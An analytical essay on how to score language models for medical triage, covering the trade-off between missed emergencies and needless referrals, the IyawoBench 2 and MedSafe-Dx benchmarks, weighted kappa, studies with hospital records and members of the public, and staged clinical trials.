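Suppose that a patient has a probability p of having an emergency. Let U be the cost of missing an emergency and O the cost of a needless referral. Sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − p) × O, and not sending them has an expected cost of p × U. Escalation is the cheaper choice when p × U is greater than (1 − p) × O, which rearranges to

p > O / (O + U)

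A patient should be referred when the chance of an emergency exceeds a threshold that depends only on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If it is 5 times as bad, the threshold is 16.7%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%.

Models behave as if they weighed missed emergencies against needless referrals at some ratio, even when they aren't given one. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated this ratio for GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go to the emergency department. A model's ratio can be inferred from the probability at which its answer switches from no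 to yes. By default, the models gave missed emergencies more weight than needless referrals, but the ratio varied with the model and its reasoning setting.

The researchers then put a ratio in the prompt for weighing missed emergencies against needless referrals, from 1 to 100 up to 100 to 1. GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely when they could reason before answering. Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction, but less than instructed. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted theirs.

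Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage in January 2026 to how it weighed missed emergencies against needless referrals, rather than to poor medical judgement. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the product, to weight a missed emergency five or ten times as heavily as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral normally adds some false alarms, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probability estimates. The 64 emergency vignettes in this analysis came from only two scenarios, asthma and ketoacidosis.

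The threshold rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 5% of patients rated at 5% have an emergency. Most of the models estimated these probabilities badly. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could have clinicians review a sample of local cases, then choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of missed emergencies and needless referrals on those cases.

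### What 99% sensitivity costs when emergencies are rare

Suppose that 1% of the people who consult a model have an emergency. The model has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity (here, the share of non-emergencies it does not escalate) of 77.5%. Among 10,000 people, 100 have an emergency, and the model catches 99 and misses one. It also escalates 22.5% of the other 9,900, which is about 2,230 false alarms. Only about one in 24 of the people it sends to hospital has an emergency.

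A second model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% would miss five emergencies and raise 990 false alarms. The first model catches four more emergencies but also raises about 1,240 more false alarms, or 309 for each extra emergency caught. It is the better choice only if a missed emergency is more than 309 times as bad as a needless referral. If 10% of people had an emergency, this threshold would be 28 times.

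If a missed emergency counts as much as 20 needless referrals, the first model does worse than a program that escalates nobody. Its errors add up to 20 + 2,230 = 2,250 units, while missing all 100 emergencies would count for 2,000. The second model's errors add up to only 1,090, so at this ratio raising the cut point is better than sending everyone home. Anyone who prefers the first model must think that a missed emergency is much worse than 20 needless trips to hospital. Many people would think so, particularly if the trips are short and the hospital has room.

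### Two measures from IyawoBench 2

Gabriel and Olawuyi introduce two measures of this trade-off in the second version of IyawoBench. One is the Escalation Bias Index, the gap between the lenient safety score and specificity. A program that answers "refer now" for everyone gets 100. The index is 47.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

A large gap is a warning that a model's safety score may come from referring too readily, but a small gap does not show that its triage is good. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest gap of the three models because the lenient score ignores the 77 emergencies that the model downgraded to "refer today". A program that chose between "refer now" and "treat here" by coin toss would have a gap of about zero.

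The other measure, expected deployment cost, uses a cost matrix: a table with a row for each correct level, a column for each answer and a cost in each cell. The calculation multiplies the share of cases in each cell by that cell's cost and adds up the results:

expected cost = Σ share(correct level i, answer j) × cost(i, j)

Gabriel and Olawuyi apply three sets of penalties for missed emergencies and needless referrals, which they describe as illustrative. Assigning "refer now" to every patient scores best in the emergency-focused scenario. Llama 3.1 8B scores best in the one designed to protect hospital capacity, despite downgrading 77% of emergencies, and Llama 3.3 70B scores best in the balanced one. They conclude that no single model is best for every health system.

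That is true, but the first two winners reflect the weights more than the models. A program that never under-triages must win if the penalty for under-triage is high enough, while a low enough penalty favors whichever model refers the fewest people. The table below uses a simplified matrix to show where the winner changes. The matrix assigns a penalty of 1 to every needless escalation and w to every under-triage, regardless of how many levels off the error is. The last two columns give the values of w for which each option has the lowest total penalty, first on IyawoBench's 200 cases and then in the earlier invented clinic, where emergencies make up only 1% of patients.

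| | Under-triaged, of 200 | Over-triaged, of 200 | Cheapest on IyawoBench | Cheapest in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 106 | 2 | w below 0.48 | w below 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 43 | 0.48 to 1.59 | Never |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 70 | 1.59 to 7.5 | 10.2 to 81 |
| Always "refer now" | 0 | 100 | Above 7.5 | Above 81 |

On the benchmark's mix of cases, Llama 3.1 8B scores best only if under-triage counts less than half as much as a needless referral, a weighting hardly anyone would accept. In the clinic, it scores best even when under-triage counts up to 10 times as much, because most patients there have minor illnesses and the other two models refer many of them. A set of weights therefore means little without the mix of patients it applies to.

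The simplified matrix is too crude for a real decision because it gives downgrading meningitis the same penalty as sending home a patient with typhoid. Setting separate penalties can again change which option ranks best. If the penalty for sending home a patient who needs same-day care is 5, Llama 3.3 70B becomes the best option in the clinic once the penalty for downgrading an emergency exceeds 19.

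The models are closest in the balanced scenario. According to the published error rates, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor Llama 3.3 70B downgraded an emergency, so their ranking depends on their other errors. Claude escalated 17 more same-day patients to "refer now" than Llama did, and referred 10 more patients who could have stayed at the clinic. Llama sent home 17 more patients who needed a hospital that day. If all needless escalations are equally bad, Llama ranks higher only when sending home a same-day patient is less than 1.6 times as bad as a needless escalation.

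Suppose instead that the penalty is 5 for sending home a same-day patient and 2 for escalating one to "refer now". For a patient who could stay, the penalty is 1 for "refer today" and 3 for "refer now". Claude's average penalty per case is then between 0.71 and 0.90, and Llama's is between 0.91 and 1.00. These are ranges because the split between the two kinds of referral is unpublished. Claude ranks first under these weights, which many clinicians would probably also consider balanced.

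The paper's Theorem 2 is meant to give a lower bound on expected cost, but it uses the average cost of an error. It needs the smallest cost, because a model that makes only the lowest-cost kind of error will have an expected cost below the stated bound.

Whoever sets the weights strongly influences which model ranks first, so their interests matter. In the first IyawoBench paper, Gabriel and colleagues disclose that the benchmark's author founded Iyawo, a clinical decision support platform that runs on Claude Sonnet. The balanced ranking doesn't favour that model, but a clinic should still set its own weights.

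### MedSafe-Dx

MedSafe-Dx uses three penalties instead of a full matrix. Cortico Health Technologies set the penalty at 7 for failing to escalate a serious case and 1 for escalating a benign one. The penalty is also 1 for a "partial", in which the model escalates a serious case but names the wrong danger. Serious and benign cases each count for half of the total, regardless of how many there are of each.

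Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of serious cases, got a partial on 5.3% and escalated 27.7% of benign cases, so its average cost is

0.5 × (7 × 0.019 + 0.053) + 0.5 × 0.277 = 0.23

A program that flags every patient as a suspected heart attack scores zero. It misidentifies the danger in 74.4% of serious cases and escalates every benign one, for a penalty of 0.5 × 0.744 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.87. Claude Opus 5.5's penalty is 73.5% lower, so its score is 73.5%.

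The table shows some of the results that Cortico published on 1 October 2026.

| | Score | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.2 | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 15.0% | 16.9% |

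Chance could explain the differences among the top five models. GPT-6.1 Sol improves on GPT-5.2 however the two kinds of error are weighted, because it missed the same share of serious cases and its rate of escalating benign cases was 11 percentage points lower. Price made little difference within one model family. GPT-6 Luna answered all 900 cases for $0.46 and GPT-6 Astra for $21.97, and each missed 14 of the 640 serious cases.

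Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* plots missed emergencies against needless escalations and draws dotted lines through points with equal scores. The slope of those lines depends on the weight given to a miss, so a reader who disagrees with that weight can redraw the lines at a different slope and see whether another model scores best.

The 7 to 1 ratio comes from triage literature where about 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage are considered acceptable. Cortico calls the ratio provisional and says it is not a measurement of harm. Because serious and benign cases count equally, the score also penalises misses more heavily than the ratio suggests. Leaving partials aside, its ranking of models is the one that would result if one patient in ten had a serious condition and a miss were 63 times as bad as a needless escalation. If instead one patient in 100 had a serious condition, and a miss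 counted as 7 units and a needless escalation as 1, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 19.9, would do better than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, with a lower total of about 180 units per 1,000 patients against about 276.

Giving every miss the same penalty also hides differences in urgency. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each missed 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers, which made up most of their misses. Those patients needed a prompt referral, but they had more time than someone whose airway is closing, and the benchmark's penalty is 7 in both cases. Apart from the two Llama models, no model missed a case of anaphylaxis, a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung.

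Some of the escalations counted as needless may be reasonable. Eighteen of the 20 models escalated at least 15 of the 18 patients whose localised swelling was labelled benign. When models from so many companies escalate patients labelled benign, clinicians should check the labels as well as the models.

Cortico has a commercial interest in this subject. Its chief executive, Van Oyen (2026), discloses in *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* that the company's intake software performs the kind of triage MedSafe-Dx tests. Cortico's chat assistant for clinicians runs on GPT-5.6 Terra, which came seventh.

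Three of the top four models helped build the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the labelling rules, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the reference answers that Cortico used to check those rules. Cortico therefore flags all three models' results, and its clinical advisers had not finished their review when it published. The scoring applies a fixed formula to public cases, so outsiders can at least rerun it with different penalties for missed emergencies and needless referrals.

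### Net benefit and weighted kappa

Medical researchers often use net benefit to compare tests. It is expected cost in another form, measured in emergencies caught:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × O / U

Prevalence is the share of people who have an emergency. In the example with a prevalence of 1% and a ratio of 20 to 1, the first model's net benefit is 0.0099 − 0.0111 = −0.0012, which is worse than escalating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero. The second model's net benefit is 0.0095 − 0.0050 = 0.0045, which is as good as catching 45 emergencies per 10,000 people with no false alarms.

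A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers can look up the result for the number of false alarms they would accept per emergency caught. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) plotted one for rules that ambulance crews can use to decide which injured patients need a major trauma centre. Four of the 22 rules tested were on the Pareto front. The most cautious of the four caught 72% of serious injuries with a specificity of 76%. A rule that caught only 37%, with a specificity of 95%, was the best choice for a service willing to accept 6 to 16 false alarms for each serious injury caught.

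Weighted kappa measures how much two sets of triage levels agree beyond chance, with partial credit for small disagreements. In the quadratic version, an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* favours this version because moving a patient from red to green is worse than moving one from red to yellow.

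Others think that weighted kappa gives too much credit for near misses. Van der Wulp, in *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, developed weights for triage that substantially lowered the measured reliability of triage systems. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that weighted kappa greatly understates disagreements of one level.

The main problem with using kappa as a safety score is that its usual weights treat errors in both directions alike. An emergency moved down one level counts the same as a same-day patient moved up one. The published rates for IyawoBench 2 imply a quadratic kappa between 0.56 and 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.47 and 0.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model that downgraded 77 emergencies could therefore score higher than the one that downgraded none. Kappa is a reasonable way to check whether two doctors label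 cases consistently, but it should not be used to decide which model is safer.

### A fixed floor or a trade-off

If a missed emergency has any finite weight, enough avoided referrals can make up for it. A minimum sensitivity, meaning the share of emergencies that must be caught, limits this trade-off because no number of avoided referrals can make up for falling below it. *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* cites an example from the American College of Surgeons, which recommends a sensitivity above 95% and a specificity above 65% for trauma triage.

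One reason to require a minimum safety score is moral, since a missed emergency can kill a patient, and shorter queues for others do not compensate that patient. Another is practical, since nobody has measured how heavily to weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals in most settings, and an evaluator can adjust the weights until a favoured model wins. A minimum of 95% on the strict safety score would exclude Llama 3.1 8B from every IyawoBench scenario, including the one it won.

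The case for trading off missed emergencies against needless referrals rests on the problems with setting a floor instead. A floor on sensitivity alone doesn't limit needless referrals, so a program that refers everyone passes it. A floor that covers both errors may be out of reach, as it was for all 22 rules that Fuller and colleagues tested.

Meeting a minimum sensitivity can also use money that would do more good elsewhere. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, simulated trauma care in England with nine triage tools. If the health service would pay £20,000 for an extra year of life in full health, the best-value tool caught 28.4% of serious injuries. At £30,000, the best-value tool caught 87.5%. A tool that caught 94.8%, close to the surgeons' target, was not the best value at any price because its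 specificity was 18.7%.

Those results depend on the assumption that over-triaged patients gain nothing from a trauma centre. When Pollard and colleagues assumed that moderately injured patients got a quarter of the benefit that severely injured ones do, the best tool at £30,000 caught 99.8% of severely injured patients and sent almost everyone to a trauma centre. The results also don't justify such low sensitivity in a chatbot. In the simulation, patients the tool missed still went to a hospital, and about a third of them later moved to a trauma centre, whereas someone a chatbot tells to stay at home has no such backup.

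A clinic can use both approaches by setting a floor first and then weighing the errors of the models that pass. It should choose the floor and a plausible range of weights before seeing any results, and calculate the weighted total of errors for its own mix of patients. Developers often leave out these choices, even for established tools. *‘Endless variation on a theme’* reviewed trauma triage tools whose developers did not state what balance of sensitivity and specificity they were aiming for.

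The floor should cover more than emergencies. On IyawoBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B both pass a floor on the strict score. If a second floor required some kind of referral for at least 80% of same-day patients, Llama 3.3 70B would fail because it sent home 21 of 60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pass, having referred 56 of 60, but it classified 51 of those patients as emergencies. A district with one ambulance might reasonably reject all three models.

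## From test scores to real patients

A clinic that has set its floors and weights still has to apply them to test scores, which may not predict what happens to patients. Real emergencies can differ from the test cases, and people may leave out the symptom that matters or ignore good advice. Researchers have studied these problems separately, using hospital records, past triage mistakes and members of the public.

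### What carries over to a clinic

Half of IyawoBench's cases are emergencies, but in a real clinic the share might be one in 100. Accuracy doesn't carry over to such a clinic because it depends on the mix of cases. The strict safety score can, since it uses only emergencies:

downgraded emergencies per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × share of emergencies × (1 − strict safety score)

Llama 3.1 8B downgraded 77% of emergencies on the benchmark. Half of the benchmark cases are emergencies, so it downgraded 385 emergencies per 1,000 cases. At the same rate, it would downgrade 7.7 emergencies per 1,000 patients in a clinic where 1% have one.

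The calculation assumes that the clinic's emergencies resemble those in the test. Of IyawoBench's 100 emergencies, 35 are severe or cerebral malaria and 30 are meningitis. Suppose every emergency in a clinic is malaria. The 23 emergencies that Llama 3.1 8B kept at "refer now" could include anywhere from 0 to 23 of the malaria cases, so its strict score in that clinic could be anywhere from 0% to 66% (23 of 35). If Gabriel and Olawuyi published the score for each illness, a clinic could weight those scores by its own mix of emergencies.

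Weighting can't correct for missing measurements or for patients who arrive at an earlier stage of illness than those in the test. Every IyawoBench vignette includes an oxygen level, but a clinic with a broken oximeter can't measure it.

### Conversations built from hospital records

Most triage tests give the model all the facts at once. In ELICITED, published in August 2026, Zhu and colleagues made the models ask for some of them. They took 4,041 visits from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of real emergency department records, and divided the facts about each visit into three groups:

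- The clinician knows the patient's age, sex, first vital signs and earlier diagnoses from the start.
- The patient knows the main complaint, the level of pain, how they arrived and which medicines they take.
- Neither knows the recorded triage level or anything that happened after triage.

One language model plays the clinician and another plays the patient. A verifier checks each fact in their conversation against the hospital record, to stop the simulated patient from inventing symptoms.

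The researchers used 1,013 of these visits to test 11 models on two tasks. In the first, each model played the clinician for up to ten rounds of questions. In the second, all the models read the same finished conversations and chose a level on the Emergency Severity Index. The table shows results for five of the models, with agreement measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| | Patient's facts obtained in ten rounds | Agreement with recorded level | Under-triage |
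|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.05 | 62.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.7% | 0.12 | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.40 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.1% | 0.30 | 33.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.52 | 41.3% |

Of the 11 models, GLM-4.7-Flash was the best at obtaining facts and the worst at judging urgency. Claude Fable 5 obtained fewer facts, but its urgency ratings agreed best with the recorded levels. A vignette test would measure only how well a model judges urgency. The models' ranking on under-triage also changes when only errors of several levels count.

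Zhu and colleagues warn against using these rates to predict performance in a hospital. They deliberately chose a sicker group of patients, 48% of whom were at the two most urgent levels. The triage nurses had also seen the patients, while the models had only a conversation. A nurse may have chosen level II because a patient looked grey and sweaty, which the conversation might not mention.

### Confidence as a warning sign

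A clinic might let a model handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a nurse. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues compared models' confidence in their severe errors with their confidence in their correct answers. They counted an error as severe when a model gave level IV or V to a patient recorded as level I or II. Most of the models with enough severe errors to compare were about as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, or more confident. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which were less confident on average when they made a severe error.

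In the psychiatric benchmark by Weilnhammer and colleagues, all 23 missed emergencies came with high stated confidence. A nurse who reviewed only the answers with lower stated confidence would have read about 73 of the 1,665 rated answers and found none of the 23.

Even for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, lower average confidence doesn't show that a nurse would catch most of the severe errors, because some may still come with high confidence. A more useful figure is the share of dangerous downgrades that the nurse would see at a given workload. Reviewing a random fifth of all cases would catch about a fifth of the downgrades. A confidence rule that sends the nurse the same number of cases is worth using only if it catches clearly more.

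A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a nurse can still be useful when a model is overconfident, but it fails if the model reports the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. For example, if a model typically reports 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, both figures may be too high, but a clinic could still send every answer below 90% to a nurse.

Asking the model twice and flagging any disagreement has a similar weakness. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 answers, so two answers would usually have given the same wrong level. A rule based on the patient's condition is safer. For example, a nurse could review anyone with convulsions or an oxygen level below 92% whom the model has not marked as an emergency, regardless of the model's confidence.

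### Comparing models with the recorded triage level

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of all 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. It compared the Emergency Severity Index level each model assigned with the one a specialised nurse had assigned.

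Quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The models were overconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, was between 10 and 36 percentage points. Answers varied substantially between repeated runs in 23% of cases. The models agreed poorly with the nurses on whether a patient needed the emergency department or an urgent care practice (kappa of at most 0.30).

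None of these figures shows how many patients the models under-triaged. The best result (0.75) came from a method that led the model through the index one question at a time. *Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting*, which appears to be the study's supplement, describes this method, and two of its rules make patients less urgent than the index would:

- A patient who needs one type of resource, such as a blood test, and has normal vital signs gets level V. Under the index, the patient should get level IV.
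- A patient who needs several types of resource always gets level III at the last step. Under the index, staff should consider level II if the patient's vital signs are dangerous.

An earlier question about high-risk situations may catch some of the patients affected by the second rule. But if the researchers ran the method as written, the approach that agreed best with the nurses also systematically under-triaged some patients.

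A larger Greek study found lower agreement. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models' triage levels with those that emergency physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients between June 2024 and July 2025. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with a weighted kappa of about 0.47 and an accuracy of 61.7%. Newer models have since replaced both.

All of these comparisons treat the triage level that staff recorded as correct, although triage staff often make mistakes. Suppose nurses recognise 66 of 100 critically ill patients, close to the rate Sax and colleagues found in California. A model that recognised all 100 would appear to over-triage 34 patients, while a model that copied the nurses would get a perfect score despite missing those 34.

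Researchers can instead check what happened to patients later, such as whether they died or went to intensive care. Wong and Wong (2026) did this for a model that retrieves reference material before answering. In secondary analyses based on outcomes, its triage looked better than the nurses' initial decisions. Wong and Wong suggest running the model alongside staff to flag high-risk patients and cases where it disagrees with the nurse.

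Outcomes can also be misleading. Someone with anaphylaxis who gets adrenaline within minutes may go home that evening, so a correct emergency rating would look like a false alarm. Other patients deteriorate in ways nobody could have predicted at triage. A fairer reference would count urgent treatments such as adrenaline as well as death and intensive care. When the model and the nurse disagree, clinicians could also review what was known at triage, without seeing either decision or the outcome.

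### Cases that had already gone wrong

Past triage errors are another source of real cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) used reports to the Swedish health inspectorate about telephone triage errors that harmed or could have harmed patients. The study tested a rule-based symptom checker, not a language model. Seven doctors played the patients and entered the symptoms from each case.

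The symptom checker gave the correct level in 356 of 390 trials (91%) and a level at least as urgent as the correct one in 365 (94%). In the 294 trials in which the patient needed immediate care, it was right in 283, for a strict safety score of 96%. In the other 11, the level it gave was at least two levels too low.

All 25 unsafe results came from four of the 64 cases. Two of these cases involved children who were very thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be signs of diabetes. The national guidelines recommend an assessment within a few hours, but the symptom checker's designers had deliberately allowed 24 hours if the child had no other warning signs. The published interval for safety (91% to 96%) was calculated as if repeated trials of the same case were independent. If each case is counted once instead, 60 of 64 were safe, with a Wilson interval of 85% to 98%.

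It is tempting to conclude that the symptom checker would have prevented more than 90% of these mistakes, but the study doesn't show this for several reasons:

- The researchers chose cases that the telephone service had got wrong, so almost any other system would look better on them. The symptom checker might make mistakes on calls that the nurses handled correctly, and the test included none of those.
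- Three-quarters of the trials needed immediate care. A program that always recommended it would have been 75% accurate and 100% safe.
- Three of the researchers set the correct levels using the same national guidelines on which the symptom checker's rules are based. The score therefore mostly measures how faithfully the software follows the guidelines.
- The researchers started with 146 reports and excluded 77 before testing, mostly because they lacked detail. They also left out very unusual presentations, such as a headache in someone who turned out to be having a heart attack.

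Cases like these are still useful for finding faults. The test revealed questions missing from the software, which its developers can add. It could also help find faults in a language model, if the model's training data didn't include the reports.

### What people do with the advice

Ilicki and colleagues excluded five cases that were too vague to test, then discarded 58 of the remaining 448 trials (13%) because the Swedish doctor entering the case had left out a symptom or added one. Patients describing their own illness have no script to follow and may not know which details matter.

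*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 people in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Each participant read a medical scenario, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

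When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models chose the correct disposition 56.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In every group that used the same models for help, participants chose the correct disposition less than 44.2% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing dispositions and worse at naming conditions. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

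The transcripts show where the advice was lost:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because participants didn't give the models all the facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information needed, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. But the larger loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

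The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, while the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

Ranji concludes from this study and the one on ChatGPT Health that patients should not use public chatbots for triage (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco). The first study only partly supports that advice. People who don't use a chatbot will use something else, and the control group chose the right level of care no more often than the chatbot users did. The better-supported conclusion is that a model's score alone does little to predict how well people will do with its help.

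All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions and giving clear advice. A higher vignette score would not show whether they are, and tests with simulated patients may not either. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. The same concern applies to the simulated patients in ELICITED.

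The participants were also not ill, so the study can't show whether someone in pain would have followed the advice. Ilicki and colleagues cite studies of Sweden's telephone advice service in which 55% to 100% of callers followed the advice they were given, depending on the setting and urgency. If a model recognises 95% of emergencies in real conversations and 80% of those patients follow its advice, only 76% of patients with emergencies will go to hospital because of it.

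### Testing a model in stages

The first stage of testing a model in a clinic is a silent trial, in which the model receives the same information as the staff at the same time, and the software records its answers without showing them to the staff. The clinic can then see, before the model affects anyone's care, how often measurements are missing, how often the model gives no readable answer and how many patients it would refer. The clinic should keep the model version and prompt fixed, because changing either would mix results from two different systems.

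A completely silent trial would be unethical if the model correctly flagged a dying patient and nobody saw the warning. A clinician who is not treating the patients should therefore promptly review anyone the model marked as an emergency but the staff sent home. The researchers should count each patient called back as a staff mistake that the model caught.

The second stage tests whether the model misses more emergencies than triage nurses do, by more than a margin fixed in advance. Both need to be judged against an independent reference, such as patient outcomes and a clinical panel. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* compares an app with professional triage of real walk-in patients, but it treats the professional's category as correct, so it can show whether the app agrees with staff but not whether it is safer. The study also included only patients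 with stable circulation, so it can't show how the app handles the sickest people.

Suppose that a trial includes 400 emergencies. The model and the nurses both miss 40 of them, the model alone misses 20, and the nurses alone miss 24. The model has missed 60 (15%) and the nurses 64 (16%), a difference of −1 percentage point. If b is the number missed only by the model, c the number missed only by the nurses and n the number of emergencies, the standard error of the difference is

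√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(20 + 24 − 16 / 400) / 400 = 1.66 percentage points

The one-sided 95% upper limit is −1 + 1.645 × 1.66, or about 1.7 points. The model passes if the margin is 3 points and fails if it is 1 point, even though the model missed fewer emergencies than the nurses. In a network with 2,000 critical patients a year, a 3-point margin would allow 60 more missed emergencies annually. If 1% of patients have an emergency, finding 400 emergencies takes about 40,000 patients, so several clinics would probably have to take part.

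Staff can then start to see the model's advice. Its effect on them needs a separate test, because people don't always use good advice well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. A cautious way to begin is to let the model raise a patient's level of urgency but never lower it. The nurse's decision then sets the minimum urgency, and the main risk is too many referrals.

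The third stage is to follow up the patients who were sent home. Without it, a clinic will overestimate the model's safety, because hospitals check only the patients the model refers. Suppose that 100 patients have an emergency, and the model refers 90 and sends 10 home. If the clinic hears about only four of those 10, the model seems to have caught 90 of 94 emergencies, or 96%, when it caught 90%.

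Following up a small random sample would rarely reveal the problem. If those 10 patients were among 8,000 sent home, a sample of 500 would contain fewer than one of them on average. The clinic should try to contact everyone within a few days and search hospital and death records for those it can't reach. Patients who don't answer the phone may be in hospital or dead, so leaving them out would hide some of the worst errors.

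The 19 health centres in Oyo State that supplied the data behind IyawoBench would be a good place for such a trial. Patients rated "treat here" on the benchmark's scale are already due for a review after 24 hours, so staff could record how each patient was doing and trace anyone who didn't return.
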